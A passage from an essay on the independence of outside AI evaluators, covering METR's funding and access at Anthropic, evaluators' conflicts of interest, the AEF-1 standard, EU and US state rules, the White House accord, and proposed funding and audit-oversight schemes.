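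Free tokens tie METR to AI companies more directly. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and Gyges estimates that they are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator has to use a company's model to test it, so charging METR for that use would make little sense. Tokens for its other research are more like a gift. If a company took offence and stopped providing them, METR would have to replace them, which it could do with its donors' money.

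METR's size limits what it can do. It has told journalists that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is little more than half a year's work for one person. That was enough to answer one well-chosen question, but not to notice most of what goes wrong in a company the size of Anthropic. METR's new funding will help, although the AI companies want to hire many of the same people.

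METR is also doing much of the outside evaluation at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It lists eight reviews and tests of individual companies' models, reports or systems between March and early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it will probably miss it at both companies, which is a good reason for the open letter's demand for several evaluators.

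Some of those other evaluators sell products. Apollo Research advertises a tool called Watcher on its website, Transluce offers one called Docent for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI. Building such tools gives evaluators expertise, and using them makes an assessment less dependent on the company's equipment. But an evaluator who hopes to sell a tool to a company may be reluctant to offend it, or may exaggerate the weaknesses that the tool addresses. Financial auditors faced the same conflict of interest when they sold consulting to their clients.

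Goodfire's position is the most awkward. The Information reported, according to Mowshowitz, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners still have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI, which might become interested again. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Those may help with individual staff who want to change employers, but a possible sale affects Goodfire as a whole.

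Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas bank supervisors are there by law and a bank can't send them away after a bad report. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access Amodei offered as permanent, but Amodei called it "ongoing", and his commitment was voluntary. METR's right to publish gives it some protection, because a company that expelled its evaluators after an unwelcome report would attract attention. That protection is weaker against small, gradual changes, such as slower answers to requests or a narrower scope next time.

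METR has described its role more modestly than Amodei's comparison with banks suggests. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Embedding has since given METR much better evidence, but no authority to make Anthropic act on its findings.

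## Rules and funding schemes for independent AI evaluation

A law could require AI companies to admit outside evaluators and act on their findings. By December 2026, Illinois had ordered large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. Most other rules are voluntary or largely let the company decide who counts as independent.

| Instrument | Must a company have an outside assessment? | Who approves assessors or enforces the rule |
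|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 standard | No | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions, if it has signed the code | The European Commission enforces the underlying AI Act |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year, for the largest online platforms | The European Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | No named body approves the auditors |
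| California SB 813 | No | A state agency approves evaluators |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | A state department approves up to five evaluators |
| White House accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | Nobody |

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter of September 2026, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and the European Commission's AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

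AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the main ones:

- **Access:** the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- **Resources:** the evaluator has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
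- **Autonomy:** the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.
- **Transparency:** the evaluator explains its methods.

AEF-1's rule on conflicts of interest also states that people should take no part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends this rule as a model.

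These conditions protect technical and managerial independence more than financial independence. The share rule applies to individuals, so it wouldn't by itself exclude an evaluator whose main donor owns part of the company. The two sides can also disagree about what counts as "enough" time. If a company offers a week and the evaluator wants two months, nobody has the power to decide. The standard is still useful in negotiations, because an evaluator can point to terms that its competitors have also endorsed.

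### European rules for AI models and online platforms

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets the developers do this themselves. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models for each of the most serious risks.

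A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for an evaluator and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. Without some standard for the search, a developer could keep citing the shortage of evaluators to avoid outside evaluation.

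To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. The code treats them as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and if the developer doesn't control their conclusions. These criteria resemble the IEEE's three-part definition. However, the developer still chooses the evaluator, and the code doesn't specify how large a fee can be before it creates dependence.

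Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European body that would vet outside evaluators, review them periodically and audit their methods, but the code didn't create one.

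The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on independence. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires each to pay for an independent audit every year. Its main conditions could be adapted for AI developers:

- The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
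- The auditor can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must have proven technical competence, expertise in risk management and professional ethics.
- The company must provide access to data and premises, answer questions and not try to influence the audit.
- The auditor must declare its interests, explain anything it could not examine, and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.
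- Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to set out how it will respond, and must justify rejecting any recommendation.

The company publishes the report and can remove confidential material, but it must send the regulators the complete version. Under a similar rule for AI developers, a public authority could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

The ban on related services would probably rule out Goodfire as OpenAI's auditor, since Goodfire helps OpenAI debug its training. It is less clear that the ban would exclude Accenture, whose other business is largely with Anthropic's customers, though a more general clause against conflicts of interest might exclude it.

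The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. But platforms choose their own auditors, and most chose large accounting firms for the first round of audits, published in late 2024. Where the law used vague terms, some auditors relied on the platform's own definitions. An auditor can satisfy every rule about fees and still lack technical independence if the company being audited sets the criteria for passing.

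### American state laws

Several American laws and bills refer to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed these laws as of October 2026.

Illinois passed the strictest of these laws, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must have a yearly audit that covers catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues found no authority designated to approve them. Whether a developer can hire and pay its own auditor will depend on how "financially independent" is interpreted. Such an auditor would fail the IEEE's test, but could pass under the rules for auditing company accounts if it owned no shares in the developer and its fee didn't depend on the result.

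California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organisations as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but no company has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The two laws could produce a supply of approved evaluators without creating any demand for them. SB 53, the California law that protects whistleblowers, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

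Connecticut's HB 5222 created a pilot in May 2026 with up to five approved IVOs. Participation is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That gives companies a reason to take part, but it also increases the temptation to look for a lenient evaluator, so the state will need to check the evaluators' work. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

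Two federal proposals would go further than most states have. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection would cover careless evaluations as well as honest mistakes. Congress has passed neither proposal, and any bill still pending in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

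### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
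2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The fourth layer is the most useful for managerial independence, because it lets the external auditor reach directors who don't run the company day to day. The accord would be stronger if it also required that those directors receive the auditor's words unedited.

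The accord doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, another could give a hostile expert access, and both could claim to have kept the promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules might bring her business, but her description of the gap is accurate.

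Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the companies under assessment will help write the criteria. According to the text, laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

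### Who audits the auditors

The most detailed proposal for independent audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came eight months before the accord. It would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and set a waiting period for people moving between an AI company and an auditor in either direction. It would also standardize terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

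Brundage and colleagues recognise that the usual caps on income from a single client, 10% or 15%, are hard to meet in an industry with so few large developers. If an auditor earned its income equally from all six companies that signed the White House accord, each would supply nearly 17% of it. A 15% cap requires at least seven clients, and a 10% cap at least ten.

A large consulting firm could easily meet either cap because it has thousands of other clients. A strict cap might exclude small specialists and favour firms that earn money by helping businesses adopt AI. A temporary, higher cap for specialists seems better, as long as they disclose each client's share of their income and someone else reviews their work.

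Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would also help honest auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an opinion piece by an auditor, warns that auditors who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't.

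The proposal also grades audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and concede that the top two aren't yet feasible. Putting the grade on the front of each report would stop a company from presenting a brief test of one model as general assurance that its systems are safe.

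Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, a non-profit developing audit standards. He told Fortune (2026) that companies were working out the norms for themselves and that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

### A compulsory fund for evaluations

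Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues set out one such scheme in detail. Under this scheme, the law would require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund. One public or non-profit body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the work.

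Before an evaluation, qualified evaluators would submit plans describing the question, their methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would reject inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest. The company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a particular skill, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

The fund would pay the evaluator for completing stages of the work, whatever the conclusion, with no bonus for finding more faults. It would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto. The scheme combines outside assignment, central payment and repeat checks, much as the Gujarat trial did.

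Withholding evidence wouldn't help a company pass, because an evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Evaluators couldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they assessed.

The scheme's main weakness is how much it requires. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that several of the necessary institutions don't exist. Leading laboratories also release a new model about every two months on average, so the model under evaluation could be replaced before a slow bidding process ends. The administrator could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to a company for two or three years.

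Two of the four authors work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, and all four are affiliated with evaluation organisations or universities that might benefit from such a fund.

### Other ways to pay

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Pressure that remains | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, through a voluntary pool | The pool's managers | A company can stop contributing | For AI safety research, but not for regular audits of developers |
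| AI companies, through a compulsory levy | A public body or fund administrator | Joint lobbying, and deadlines attached to the fees | For accounting oversight and drug review, but not for AI audits |
| Insurers | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | The wish to sell policies | On a small scale, for AI agents |
| Governments | A regulator or public institute | Political aims and budget cuts | Yes, but often with the developer's voluntary cooperation |
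| Customers | The customer in theory, often the supplier in practice | Customers wait for each other to pay | For software security, where the supplier usually pays |
| Philanthropists | The donor picks whom to fund, and the developer decides whom to admit | Donors' opinions, and reliance on companies for access | Yes, including METR |

A voluntary funding pool weakens each company's influence without removing it. If six companies contribute equally and one leaves in protest, the evaluators lose a sixth of their income instead of all of it. But the company that leaves may escape evaluation.

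Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users can post, shows that a voluntary arrangement can give a reviewer some independence from the company that funds it. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. Meta can't cut off the money in the middle of a dispute, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

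Companies can't opt out of a levy, but it can still create schedule pressure. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed some of their data. Even so, evaluators funded by an AI levy should avoid promising companies a verdict by a fixed date.

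AIUC, which insures businesses against failures of their AI agents, has joined the American accountants' professional body in offering a combined audit and technical certification. Desai notes that the certification includes new tests every quarter. Extending this arrangement to frontier models would be difficult because the losses from a catastrophe would far exceed any policy limit.

Governments can pay for tests themselves. The US standards agency, NIST, runs a programme in which organisations supply private datasets and developers submit models for testing on them. The developers don't see the data beforehand, so they can't train a model to pass, but they choose whether to take part. A regulator can also order a test and make the company pay for it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does this with banks, although sometimes the bank appoints the reviewer. An AI regulator with this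 power should appoint the reviewer itself.

Philanthropists have paid for much of the early work. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for AI evaluation until April 2025 and expected to give each funded project between $200,000 and $5 million. Such grants last up to two years, long enough to build a test but not to keep a team of evaluators inside several companies.

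### Who controls the computers

An evaluator with secure funding may still depend on a company's computers. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control over the models, computing power, data and money the evaluation needs. They examined documents from twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by a network of government AI institutes.

In a 2025 exercise to test AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. The Kenyan researchers helped decide what to test but may not have been able to repeat the test themselves. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources for it had at most partial independence.

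The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, which may omit informal arrangements. But their distinction also applies to well-funded evaluators. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but they count computing credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By this measure, METR has more control over its funding than over its computing resources, because it relies on free tokens from AI companies.

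A fund that covered computing as well as salaries would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers but not remove it, because an outsider can run a confidential model only on terms the developer accepts. A legal right of access matters more than money for evaluating those models.

### Objections

There may not be enough qualified people to evaluate AI systems independently. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. Strict independence rules would shrink it further. An engineer who had to wait a year after leaving an AI company before evaluating models would miss about six new ones at the current pace. A less wasteful rule would bar her only from evaluating her former employer's models and let her examine other companies' models immediately. Teams could also combine a few technical specialists with experienced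 auditors, who know how to test a company's records and controls.

Leaks are a more serious objection to wide access. Someone who stole a model or learned how to defeat its safeguards could do great harm, and every additional evaluator is another target. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, supports outside assessments only "where appropriate". Some caution is reasonable, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of what is appropriate. When researchers ask for platform data under the Digital Services Act, they must show that they need it, and the platform can propose an alternative. A neutral arbitrator could apply the same test to requests for AI developers' secrets.

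Compulsory audits could also turn into box-ticking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that specified today's tests in detail might soon require evaluators to measure the wrong things. NAAIMES (2026), the network of government institutes behind the joint exercises, issued guidance for outside evaluators in July, but the guidance covers only automated evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures and having findings expire when the facts behind them change. This makes audits harder to compare, but comparing scores is of little use once the test is obsolete.

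Some evaluators have political or ideological aims. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture", a term they take from Bogen and others, in which evaluators and AI company staff share the same ideas about which dangers matter. They propose disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts, but say that nobody yet knows how to detect or manage ideological ones. Their paper argues that evaluators should pay more attention to everyday harms and less to catastrophes, which is also a value judgement. Lawmakers can limit the problem by deciding which risks require a test and how much risk is acceptable, leaving evaluators to report what they find. Assigning evaluators with different outlooks would also help.

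Governments aren't neutral either. They buy AI systems, want their own countries' companies to succeed and may be in disputes with particular developers. According to Basu, Trump increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The US government also reviews some models before release. Tech Policy Press reports that an executive order allows up to 30 days for this, but that the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the period began, what could extend it and what happened when it ran out. An agency with that much discretion could hold back a safe model for political reasons or approve a dangerous one. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make either decision harder to hide.
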